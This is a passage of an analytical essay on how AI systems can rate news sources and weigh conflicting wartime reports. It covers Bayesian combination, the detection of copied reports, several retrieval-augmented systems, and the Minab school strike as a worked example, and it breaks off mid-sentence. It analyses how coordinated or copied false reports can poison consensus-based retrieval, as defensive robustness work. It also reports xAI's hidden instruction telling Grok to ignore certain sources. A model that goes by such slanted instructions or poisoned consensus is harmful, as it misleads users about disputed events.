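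NewsGuard answers that its criteria are non-political and that it has scored Fox News above the left-leaning MSNBC, but a comparison of two outlets is weak evidence. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) provides better evidence. It reports that conservative Twitter users shared more low-quality news than liberal users, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, judged the quality of the sites. A gap between the scores of left- and right-leaning outlets therefore doesn't prove bias, although NewsGuard could still have misjudged particular outlets.

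NewsGuard marked down Consortium News, a left-leaning American site, over articles about Ukraine, including one that described the 2014 change of government as a US-backed coup. Consortium News sued in 2023, objecting that NewsGuard had found fault with a handful of articles but attached its warning to the whole archive. It also pointed to NewsGuard's contract with the Pentagon. NewsGuard said the contract covered data on foreign disinformation and had nothing to do with its ratings. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2025.

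The lawsuit failed, but the objection to a single score for a whole site is sound. The Pentagon contract and the later federal pressure also matter because the United States has since fought Iran, which means that a party to that war is a former customer of NewsGuard and has also investigated it. A chatbot company that relied on NewsGuard alone would be exposed to the same pressure.

### Wikipedia's list of sources

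Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia keep a public list of sources they have repeatedly argued about, and rate each as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. The most serious rating short of a technical block is "deprecated", which means editors should almost never cite the source except for uncontroversial facts about itself. Anyone can read the arguments behind a rating, and editors can reopen the question when they have new evidence.

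The list often distinguishes between the subjects a source covers, which NewsGuard's total score does not. In a 2019 discussion of TASS, editors considered it fairly reliable for statements by the Russian government but found deficiencies in its other reporting. They rate Al Jazeera as generally reliable but note that many editors consider it biased on the Arab–Israeli conflict and on subjects where Qatar has an interest. Editors had deprecated RT and Sputnik by the end of 2020, more than a year before the full-scale invasion.

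The most disputed decision on Gaza concerned the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. In June 2024 Wikipedia editors judged it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, largely because they thought its advocacy for Israel affected its accuracy. They still accepted it on antisemitism unconnected with Israel. The ADL rejected the decision, and more than 40 Jewish organisations protested to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. The foundation replied that volunteers make these decisions. Editors also rate The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian site, as generally unreliable, so the list does not simply favour one side.

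A Wikipedia rating still depends on who takes part in the discussion. A few dozen people can settle one, and those with the time to argue about Gaza are likely to have strong views on it. To limit this, Wikipedia expects the editor who closes a discussion to weigh the arguments against written policy, not count votes. Outsiders can check whether the editor did so, which they cannot do with a company's private deliberations. The process is slow, though, and many local sources have never been discussed.

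### The model as rater

A model can rate a source that no human has rated, in almost any language and for the exact claim at hand. Yang and Menczer (2025) tested such ratings in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* by asking nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news sites. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and human experts.

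Asking a second model is a weak check because both models may have learned the same mistakes. All nine models tested favoured left-leaning American outlets by default. When the researchers told a model to take on a partisan role, its ratings moved strongly towards that party. This may not hold for supporters of Russia or Ukraine, but a developer could easily test it.

The larger models more often declined to rate a site for lack of information, while the smaller ones made more errors. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) tested only whether GPT-4 could label a site's politics from its web address. Its labels correlated at 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, but it declined to label about two-thirds of the sites, especially the less popular ones. Declining is the right response to an unknown source and is equivalent to an F in the Admiralty Code. But it also means that the model lacks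 the information to rate the obscure sites that most need ratings in wartime.

When a model does rate an unfamiliar site, it may react to style. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) examined which words models associate with credible and unreliable outlets. In a later version of the study, the models' ratings often matched the experts', but Loru and colleagues concluded that the models tended to confuse the form of a text with its reliability. The Foundation to Battle Injustice benefits from this confusion because it writes like a human rights group. These studies used older models, and current ones can search for a site's owner before rating it.

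Developers also influence the ratings through their instructions. According to NPR, OpenAI's published rules require its models to use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. But scientific support is rarely enough to establish who fired a missile, and the model must still decide which sources are reliable.

xAI went further with Grok. Instructions it published in May 2025 told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A version from that July told it to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This is reasonable advice about opinion columns. But if a model extends the same suspicion to factual reporting, it loses the distinction between a newspaper that publishes corrections and a ministry that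 does not.

Publishing reliability ratings matters because developers can otherwise hide how their models treat sources. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. A developer could hide a similar rule about an army or a government, and the outlets affected would have no rating to dispute.

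### Dividing the work

None of these arrangements does well on all four tests:

| Arrangement | One standard for all belligerents | Adapts when a war begins | Rates by subject | Open to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | No, it covers Russian outlets | Yes, within a week in 2022 | No | In court |
| State Media Monitor | Yes, for control | Only after someone identifies a new outlet | No | On the facts of control |
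| NewsGuard | Same criteria, uneven coverage | Partly | Not in its total score | Before and after publication |
| Wikipedia's list | In principle, but it depends on who takes part | Slowly | Often | In public discussion |
| The model's judgement | Untested for wars | At once | Possible | Hardly |

Different parties should handle different parts of a source's rating. A registry can record who controls an outlet, since evidence can settle that question. Several outside raters can assess the outlet's track record, preferably by subject, and the system should preserve their disagreements rather than average the ratings. The model is best placed to judge whether the source could have known about a particular event, because no list made in advance can include that. The system should record legal bans in a separate field.

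The chatbot company still has to choose the raters, so it should publish its choices and the reasons for each grade. It can test for a double standard by giving the model the same record and the same claim under each belligerent's name. If the grade changes, the company has to explain why.

If the company reviews only the grades that someone appeals, the ratings will gradually shift in favour of the sources with the most staff. Defence ministries have press offices that can contest every low grade, while a three-person monitoring group in a besieged town probably won't know it has received one. The company should also review a random sample of the grades that no one appeals.

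## Combining conflicting reports and discounting copies

Once a system has graded the reliability of a ministry, its enemy and a monitor, it still has to work out which account of a strike is most probable. The standard method uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. It assigns each report a likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios. This works well when the reports are independent, but badly when some are copies.

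### The rule for independent reports

Let *G* be the claim that the accused army carried out the strike, and *E* a report about it. The vertical bar means "given":

P(*G* | *E*) = P(*E* | *G*) × P(*G*) ÷ P(*E*)

The same formula gives the probability of not-*G*, the claim that the army did not do it. Dividing the first formula by the second removes P(*E*), the overall probability of the report, which is hard to estimate. What remains is

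posterior odds = prior odds × P(*E* | *G*) ÷ P(*E* | not-*G*)

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The last part is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent.

A second report multiplies the odds again, but its ratio has to take the first report into account:

P(*E*₂ | *G*, *E*₁) ÷ P(*E*₂ | not-*G*, *E*₁)

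The two reports are independent if, once we know who carried out the strike, the first doesn't help us predict whether the second will appear. In that case, *E*₁ drops out of this expression, and we can calculate the ratios separately and multiply them.

A routine denial is weak evidence. If an army would deny a strike whether or not it was guilty, the probability of a denial is almost the same in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. The same is true of a lawyerly or very detailed denial if the army would also have issued it when guilty.

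### A denial, an accusation and an image

Suppose that a missile has hit a market and that, before any reports arrive, the accused army is as likely to be guilty as not. The army denies it, the enemy accuses it, and an independent group analyses satellite images and concludes that the missile came from the army's side. All the figures are invented:

| Report | Probability if guilty | Probability if not | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability of guilt so far |
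|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 1 | 50% |
| The accused denies it | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| The enemy accuses it | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Imagery points to the accused | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 15.96 | 94% |

The two belligerents' reports together move the probability by only seven points. Nearly all of the change comes from the imagery. The analysts would find evidence against a guilty army only 60 per cent of the time, but their report is strong evidence because they would rarely blame an innocent one. To set such a ratio, a rater needs to know how often the source makes the same accusation when it is false.

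The 0.70 for the enemy's accusation is an average over the different ways the army could be innocent. The enemy might accuse the army 98 per cent of the time if one of the enemy's own missiles went astray, and 42 per cent of the time if a gas tank exploded. If those two explanations are equally likely, the average is 70 per cent. Once investigators rule out the gas tank, the figure rises to 98 per cent and the accusation's ratio falls to 1. A system should therefore recalculate the older ratios when new evidence rules out an explanation.

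The 1.00 probability that an innocent army issues a denial is a simplification. A real system should avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 because they rule out accidents. With the 1.00, a missing denial would prove the army guilty, even though its press office may only have lost its internet connection.

Nobody knows these probabilities to two decimal places, and a language model's figures would mostly be guesses. But a designer can have the system try a range of values. If the denial's ratio is between 0.9 and 1, the accusation's between 1 and 1.6, and the imagery's between 4 and 20, the probability of guilt is between 78 and 97 per cent, so the army is the more likely culprit throughout. Without the imagery, the range is 47 to 62 per cent, which is not enough to settle whether the army was responsible.

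The starting odds need the same treatment. If the accused army had few aircraft in the area, and the prior probability of its guilt was therefore 20 per cent instead of 50, the same three reports would raise it to 80 per cent instead of 94. The prior must also reflect only what was known before the reports. If a model starts from 70 per cent because the headlines blame the army, and then multiplies the odds by the accusation's likelihood ratio, it counts the accusation twice.

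### Three copies of one accusation

Suppose there is no imagery and three news sites republish the enemy's accusation without checking it. A system that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.4 three more times. The odds rise from 1.33 to 3.65 and the probability of guilt from 57 to about 78 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the missile.

The formula for a second report shows why copies should add nothing. A site that republishes every statement from the enemy's defence ministry will republish this accusation whether it is true or false. Once the ministry has made the accusation, the copy is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Enough copies wrongly counted as independent can outweigh good evidence. Eight accusations counted this way multiply the odds by almost 15, which is more than the imagery does.

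A republished report adds evidence if the outlet would have held the story back had its own checks failed. Suppose a newspaper calls the local hospital before printing an accusation, and would print it 60 per cent of the time if it was true and 40 per cent if it was false. Its article has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, even though the accusation came from someone else. A model should give some weight to an article that describes such checks, but an article that only says "according to the ministry" deserves none on the question of who fired.

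*Circular reporting* occurs when several outlets repeat one claim and the repetitions look like separate confirmations. Sometimes the claim returns to the outlet that started it. For example, a website publishes a rumour, an official repeats it at a press conference, and the website then reports that the government has confirmed its story. Each step can be honest if the official did not know where an aide had found the claim. In 2002, German and American intelligence officers each became more confident in Curveball because of the other service, in much the same way. A chatbot's answer can also become part of the loop if a user posts it online and a later search returns the post as a source.

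### How to find the copies

The first step is to trace a claim to its earliest publication by following links and phrases such as "as reported by" and comparing dates. Dates can mislead, however. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, lists United Airlines' "second bankruptcy" among the false stories that spread across many sources. In September 2008 an article about the airline's real bankruptcy in 2002 resurfaced without its date, and investors sold the shares because they took it for current news. The earliest page a system finds may also be a copy, because publishers can change a page's date and the original may be a post in a private channel that no search engine has indexed.

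Shared wording is another sign of copying. A program can cut each article into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and count how many runs two articles have in common. Long matches rarely happen by chance, but two reporters at the same press conference will quote the same sentences without copying each other. Comparing meanings instead of words will catch some of the paraphrases and translations that this test misses, but it will also match independent accounts of the same event.

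Shared errors are especially useful for detecting copies because they survive translation. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) applied this idea to databases that disagree. The later article *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that accurate sources share many correct facts, so agreement on the truth is little evidence of copying. Two sources that share many false values are much more likely to have a common origin.

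A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct report. Suppose two outlets each report the right death toll 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong tolls. If they work independently, the chance that both publish the same wrong number is 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.004. If the second always copies the first, the chance is 0.2. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 50. The chance that both publish the correct number is 0.64 if they work independently and 0.8 if the second copies, so a shared correct number multiplies the odds by only 1.25. It would take 18 shared correct numbers to outweigh one shared error as evidence of copying.

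A shared error is weaker evidence of copying on yes-or-no questions. If the only possible error is to blame the wrong army, independent outlets will often make the same mistake, and one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 5 instead of 50. A system should look for shared errors in the spelling of names, unit numbers and casualty figures, since there are many ways to get those wrong.

The method can also suggest which source copied from the other. *Data Fusion* recommends comparing the accuracy of the facts two sources share with each source's overall accuracy. If a local newspaper is usually right about its own town but mostly wrong in the stories it shares with a ministry's website, it is probably copying those stories. Bayesian models combine these clues into a probability of copying for every pair of sources and reduce the weight of a likely copier's vote. In the article's example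 of five sources, two copy from a third, and one of the copiers adds errors. Under a simple vote, the third source's mistakes could get three votes out of five.

An outlet may copy only a small part of its material, so low overlap with other sources does not prove that it is independent. A covert outlet that writes its own football reports but copies its war news would look independent on average. Detecting copying also requires knowing which claims are false, and during a war many are still in dispute. The system can start with errors that investigators have already established, then apply what it learns about the outlets to new claims.

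If two newspapers share an error, they may both have taken it from a third source, such as a wrongly captioned photograph. Their reports then count as only one piece of evidence, even though neither copied the other. Grouping reports by their apparent origin is therefore safer than labelling individual outlets as copiers. The system can give each group one ratio and raise it only for members that did their own checks.

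### Withdrawing a claim and its copies

Grouping copies with their original also helps a system handle retractions. Suppose the enemy withdraws its accusation because its radar operators misread a track. A system that had counted the accusation and its three copies as four independent reports might delete only the original. The odds would then be 0.95 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or 2.6, giving a 72 per cent probability of guilt based entirely on a claim the enemy has withdrawn. If the system also removes the copies, only the denial remains and the probability returns to 49 per cent.

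The Defense Intelligence Agency's fabrication notice of 2002 failed because nobody attached it to the original report. On the web, copies may also remain online after the original is gone. If the ministry deletes its statement, a search returns only the republished copies, with no notice of the withdrawal. The system therefore needs to keep a record of each claim's origin after the page disappears. When the origin is withdrawn, the system can then change the ratio for the whole group in one step.

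A retraction is also a report, with its own likelihood ratio. It is good evidence that the first version was wrong when an outlet explains its mistake and publishes the corrected figure, but very little evidence when an editor in an occupied town withdraws a story after a visit from soldiers. In the second case, the system should keep the original claim at a reduced weight and record how the withdrawal came about.

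Finally, the system has to revise any reliability score that depended on the withdrawn claim. If it gave an outlet credit for agreeing with the accusation, it should remove that credit.

### Learning reliability from agreement

Several systems automate parts of this work, differing mainly in where they get information about reliability. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, which estimates reliability from how often sources agree.

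RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate and has the language model answer a set of test questions from one source at a time. If the source's documents do not support an answer, RA-RAG replaces it with "I don't know". It then groups answers that mean the same thing. At first every source has one vote. The system takes the winning answer to each question as true, without human fact-checking, and scores each source by the share of its answers that match the winners. It then repeats the vote, giving more weight to sources that scored well, until the weights stabilize. When a user asks a new question, RA-RAG consults the highest-scoring sources that have something relevant, usually four, and takes a weighted vote.

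Hwang and colleagues tested this on three sets of general-knowledge questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. In the hardest test there were nine sources. Honest ones supplied true documents 90 per cent of the time, and liars did so 10 per cent of the time. These are the shares of correct answers on Natural Questions with a small Llama 3 model:

| Liars among nine sources | Ordinary retrieval | Simple majority vote | RA-RAG |
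|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

RA-RAG nearly matched a version that knew the true reliability of every source. Its method relies on agreement between sources, but it worked even when seven of nine were liars because the liars in the test did not coordinate. The researchers wrote nine different wrong answers to each question, and every lying source picked one at random. Two liars who both gave a false answer therefore agreed only one time in nine, while honest sources mostly agreed with each other.

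The weights also assume that there are many possible answers. RA-RAG calculates a source's weight by multiplying its estimated reliability by the number of possible answers, which it sets to the number of sources, and subtracting 1. With nine sources, one that is right 40 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.6. That makes sense for a question with nine possible answers, where guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. But if only two armies could have fired a missile, the same source is worse than a coin toss, and its report should count slightly against the claim it makes. Hwang and colleagues note that the number of possible answers can be set lower. Setting it to 2 changes the source's weight to −0.2.

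Hwang and colleagues tested their method on real sources by estimating the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from 20 Google News results. For the first politician, the estimate was 0.175 and the true figure 0.165. For the news account, the estimate was 0.66 and the true figure 0.74, and the system judged only about 80 per cent of individual posts correctly. They attribute this to the small number of sources that could confirm recent posts. A reporter who is first with a true story about a war would face the same disadvantage, because nobody else has confirmed it yet. The results for the politicians may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the correct verdicts came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the news search could have found PolitiFact's own articles.

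### Telling the model about the outlet

Another approach takes reliability from human raters. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built the CONFACT dataset from 611 claims on which web pages disagree. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Emmanuel Macron. The Iranian agency Mehr reported it and the BBC contradicted it.

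The researchers added information about each outlet, mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, at three stages. They removed pages from low-rated outlets, moved credible outlets up the ranking, or left the pages alone and gave the model a description of each outlet to read beside its text. The descriptions worked best. For a Llama 3.1 model that answered directly, they raised the F1 score, which here weights true and false claims equally, from 66.1 to 68.0. The score reached 69.3 when a language model wrote descriptions for outlets the raters had not covered. Removing pages left the score almost unchanged at 66.3, and reranking lowered it to about 63.

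Ge and colleagues report a ten-point gain for Llama, but their results table shows about three points when the answering method is the same. Llama also scored 68.5 without any descriptions when it reasoned step by step, so a better prompt could produce most of the improvement. The order of the three stages is more useful than the size of the gain. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible page is not always the most relevant one, and that filtering can remove evidence the model needs to recognise a falsehood. This supports labelling belligerents' statements rather than blocking them.

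CONFACT also shows that a majority vote can mislead. When the models judged each paragraph separately and took a vote, their accuracy was about 80 per cent, among the highest in the test. But 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well. The vote's F1 score was only about 46. A wartime test made up mostly of debunked rumours would also reward answering "no", and a system that had learned to do so would reject true reports of atrocities.

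### Choosing a winner or reporting the dispute

RA-RAG always selects one answer if any source has one, but some disputes need different treatment. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved documents in pairs and classifies each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion before resolving it. For a temporal conflict, such as one between an old and a new vitamin guideline, it prefers the latest document. For opinions, it presents every view with its source. For factual conflicts, it scores the documents on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others, and gives most weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most.

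ConflictRAG answered 66 to 71 per cent of questions correctly on three sets with conflicting evidence (ConflictQA, NQ-Conflict and AmbigQA). That was 5.3 to 6.1 points more than the same model scored when prompted to find and resolve conflicts in one step. Another language model graded the answers, and ConflictRAG's tidy annotations may have raised its scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the annotations and assumed that the single-step prompt had no such advantage, ConflictRAG still led by 3.1 to 3.7 points.

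Sorting conflicts by type suits war reports, where conflicts have several causes. But the system identified the right type only 74 per cent of the time on one dataset and 66 per cent on another. If it mistakes a dispute over responsibility for a temporal conflict, it favours the army that issued the latest statement. If it mistakes the dispute for a difference of opinion, it gives both sides equal space. Even correctly classified disputes are a problem, because authority and recency had the largest weights in the factual scoring. Two defence ministries may score the same on authority, and recency would then favour the one that publishes faster.

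*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that can abstain instead of choosing an answer. A small language model estimates how strongly each of five retrieved passages supports each possible answer. The system then divides each passage's total weight of 1 between the answers and a remainder for ignorance. When it combines two passages that support different answers, it moves 60 per cent of the conflicting weight into the remainder instead of sharing it all between the answers. If the final remainder is below 0.35, the model answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and at 0.65 or above it abstains.

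The main test used ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark. The share of responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim fell to 34.8 per cent, from 45.3 per cent for the best earlier system in the comparison. The share that properly explained a disagreement rose from 35.2 to 51.2 per cent. Gains on ConflictQA were similar, and on MuSiQue, where the evidence does not conflict, the new system did almost as well as the earlier one. The improvement came with more refusals, 39 per cent against 25 per cent on the ambiguous questions. Across the evaluation, a little over a quarter of the new system's refusals were unnecessary.

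This is closer to what a wartime answer needs, but Hossain and colleagues treat every passage as equally reliable, and any passage that repeats an answer adds weight to it. Their formulas show how much damage one copy can do. Suppose one passage blames army A and another blames army B, each with a weight of 0.8 and a remainder of 0.2:

conflicting weight = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

shared ignorance = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

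new remainder = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42

With a remainder of 0.42, the system rightly explains that the sources disagree. If a third passage copies the first, the same calculation reduces the remainder to 0.22 and gives army A a weight of 0.71. The system then names army A as the culprit without mentioning the dispute.

The order of the passages also matters. If the system combines the original and its copy first and adds the passage that blames army B last, the remainder is 0.47 and the system reports the disagreement after all. A search engine's ranking could therefore determine whether the user hears of the second account. Removing copies before combining the passages would prevent both problems in this example.

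### Judging the fact without the source

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts instead of sources or documents. The system breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model rates each statement from 0 to 10 based on whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is genuine. The system then combines this rating with the statement's relevance to the question and links the best statements into a chain that leads to an answer.

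The test used three sets of questions that each require several facts (HotPotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue), with false documents added. With a Llama 3 model, one false document per question reduced an ordinary system's share of exact answers on HotPotQA from 50 to 19 per cent. ReliableRAG raised this to 53 per cent when the researchers told it which documents were false. When it judged credibility itself, it reached 40 per cent, against 39 for a system that discarded documents with low scores. It led that system by about 4 and 6.5 points on the other two datasets.

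The results with the true labels are an upper limit, since nobody can supply such labels for last night's air strike. The model's own ratings would probably be worse in a war than in this test, where the false documents contradicted facts from Wikipedia, many of which the model could have learned in training. Its training would not have covered a new event. Given the statement "army A, struck, the market", the model can confirm that army A and the market exist, but it can only guess whether one struck the other, and its guess will depend on what it learned about army A in training. Breaking a report into short statements may also remove words such as "a spokesman alleged", so that the reader can no longer see whose claim it was.

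### When the liars agree

Coordinated lying is the obvious attack on any system that learns from agreement among sources, and it is common in war. Outlets loyal to a government repeat its account because they have to or because they believe it. Suppose RA-RAG uses nine outlets, five loyal to army A and four to army B, and estimates their reliability from 100 questions. On 80 routine questions, all nine give the same correct answer. On the other 20, which concern responsibility for civilian deaths, each outlet repeats its own army's account, and army B's is true every time.

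In the first vote, army A's version wins all 20 disputed questions by five to four. Army A's outlets then score 100 per cent and army B's score 80, so the second vote is even more one-sided and the estimate settles on the wrong answer. When a user later asks about a new strike, RA-RAG uses the four highest-scoring outlets, all loyal to army A, and the user receives a unanimous false answer. Adding two honest monitors at the start would have reversed the result, so the estimate depended on how many outlets each side had.

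Hwang and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, because their liars chose false answers independently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency criterion may favour a mistaken majority. Leaving it out reduced the accuracy of source selection by only 2.1 per cent, so a wartime version could drop it with little loss. *RAGSentinel* (2026), another defence based on consensus, warns against treating it as a complete solution where honest documents may not be the majority.

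ReliableRAG came closest to testing coordinated lies. Jiang and colleagues wrote up to three false documents for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer, and accuracy fell only slightly as the number rose. Scoring each fact has an advantage over voting because the score does not depend on how many documents repeat the fact. But it protects users only when the model can recognise the falsehood.

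None of the five projects reports separate results for wartime claims. CONFACT uses claims from professional fact-checkers on many subjects, and the others use general-knowledge questions, apart from RA-RAG's small test on two politicians and a news account. Their gains show that the methods can work when someone already knows the right answer and the sources make errors independently, but not how well the methods would handle claims from a ministry and its loyal press.

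The most promising repair is to measure truth by more than agreement. A designer could start with claims that physical evidence or leaked records have since settled, like the Russian death registrations that reporters checked in 2026, and keep those answers fixed while the system counts votes on the rest. In the example above, fixing even a few of the 20 disputed answers would lower the scores of army A's outlets. Fixing ten would bring both armies' outlets to 90 per cent, and fixing eleven would put army B's ahead. The system should also merge outlets with a common origin before it counts votes, and keep separate scores for routine news and for claims about who is responsible for deaths.

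## Writing the answer, with the Minab school strike as the example

After a system estimates how probable each account of a strike is, it has to summarize the result in a few sentences, and many readers will stop after the first. The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a good test of how to write those sentences, because people asked chatbots about it from the first hours and the best answer changed within days.

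### Attributing claims or judging between them

*Attribution* means reporting who claims what and letting the reader judge. *Adjudication* means stating which account the evidence supports. On 3 March, Global News (2026) used attribution when it wrote of "what Iran says was an Israeli-U.S. strike". Four months later, Frankel (2026) used adjudication in the headline *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

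One argument for attribution alone is that a model knows little on the first night. It cannot visit the site or phone a witness, and its training ended before the event. If it picks the wrong side, it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. "Iran says the United States hit the school" was true on 28 February and would have been true even if Iran had been lying. Another argument is that attribution limits the power of a few AI companies, which would otherwise judge disputed strikes for readers in all the countries involved.

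The main objection is false balance, or presenting two accounts as equally well supported when they are not. If a model wrote in December that Iran blamed the United States and that President Donald Trump had blamed Iran, both statements would be accurate, but the reader would wrongly conclude that nobody knew who fired.

Attribution can mislead on the first night too. *The New York Times* attributed the al-Ahli accusation to Palestinian officials in its early headline, but the coverage still misled readers, partly because it did not make clear that nobody could yet verify the claim. An answer should therefore include both who made a claim and whether anyone else has checked it.

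A model should attribute claims to their sources while the only evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer, or while reasonable changes to the estimates would change which account is likelier. It should adjudicate once evidence that outsiders can check favours one account across the whole range of estimates, but still give the other side's denial a clause. It should make this choice separately for each question, since the evidence may show that a strike happened long before it shows who carried it out.

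### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, calls for reliable sources. A 2025 version also ranks the possible outcomes when an answer is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It also says Claude should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites, and that balance on contested questions does not justify false balance where the evidence is clear. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed and when sources may "carry a particular viewpoint".

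Both companies' rules favour adjudication when the evidence is good enough, but they do not define how much evidence about an air strike is enough. OpenAI's ranking does not supply a threshold either. Suppose a designer scores the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the model's preferred account has a probability *p* of being right. The expected scores are:

confident answer = 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

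hedged answer = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

no answer = 0

Above 50 per cent the confident answer scores best, and below 50 per cent giving no answer does, so hedging never scores best. Training a model with these scores would teach it to sound certain at 51 per cent. If a confident wrong answer loses 6 points instead of 2, the confident answer's expected score becomes 8*p* − 6. Hedging is then best between 50 and 83 per cent, and the confident answer is best above that. The numbers are invented, but the penalty for confident mistakes should be high in a war, because a false accusation can lead to revenge attacks.

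### Where to put the doubt

Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France gave its caveats too late. It opened with the story it wrongly attributed to the magazine *Le Point* and included caveats only in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than none but doubted that they excuse an answer that repeats disinformation first.

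A better answer would have opened with "I found no official confirmation of this claim" and stated whether the story appeared on the magazine's own website, which the model could have checked with one more search.

The model must also attach the doubt to the right part of the sentence. Global News cited Iran for the claim about who fired, but said without attribution that the strike had "claimed over 150 lives", although that number also came from Iranian officials. A model that copied the sentence would make the toll look better established than it was.

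Readers disagree about the meaning of words such as "likely" as much as Samet's captains did, so an answer should also give the reason for its judgment, for example that weapons experts have identified the missile in a video. It should use "confirmed" only for claims that a second source has checked with its own access to the evidence.

Links do not replace this wording. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference paper, Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they checked the citations. Reported trust is not the same as belief in a particular claim, but the result suggests that links can make a weak answer more persuasive.

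The linked pages may not support the answer either. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI overviews. Google replied that overviews sometimes draw on several pages. A system should place each link beside the words it supports and state whether the linked page contains original reporting on the claim or only repeats it.

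When a model abstains, it should specify which part of the question it cannot answer and what evidence is missing. "I can't verify this" is less useful than "no outside expert has examined the missile fragments yet". The answer also needs a date, since users save and repost answers. It should mention any pending inquiry that could change it.

### Grading the claims about Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys and girls on separate floors, although most reports call it a girls' school. It stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Missiles hit the school and the compound late in the morning of 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran.

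Users asked whether the strike had happened, how many people had died and who had fired. The table grades the main claims on the Admiralty Code. Each letter rates the best source for the claim on that date. The grades are illustrative, and another rater might move some of them by a step.

| Claim | Evening of 28 February | 10 March | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile hit the school and killed children | B2 | B1 | B1 |
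| The death toll given by Iranian officials | D3 | D2 | C2 |
| American forces fired the missile | D3 | B2 | B1 |
| An Iranian missile went astray | F4 | F5 | F5 |

### The first evening

Iranian news outlets began reporting the strike early that afternoon. They gave a first toll of five and expected it to rise. President Masoud Pezeshkian blamed the United States and Israel. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi posted a picture of the building and wrote that dozens of children had died.

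The United States first responded on 1 March, when a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the command was looking into the reports. On 4 March an Israeli army spokesman said he knew of no Israeli operation in the area.

Meanwhile, Israeli accounts and Iranian opposition accounts that support the exiled monarchy blamed a failed Revolutionary Guards missile. They offered photographs that turned out to be from Zanjan, a city in north-western Iran. Other users claimed the footage of the school came from old attacks in Pakistan or Afghanistan.

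The best evidence that the strike had happened came from Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking project that works from outside Iran. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, Factnameh began checking videos in the first hours and traced key footage to the school. ASL19, a Canadian technology group, describes Factnameh as its own project, so its account is not independent. But others could repeat the work by comparing the footage with older pictures of the building, and major news organisations also verified videos of the destroyed school.

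The other claims were much weaker. Iran's government had a strong motive to blame its attackers, but those attackers were bombing the country that morning, so the accusation was possible. The misfire claim came from channels with no known record. It deserved a 4 rather than a 5, because misfires do happen, as one probably did at al-Ahli. A model could have answered that evening:

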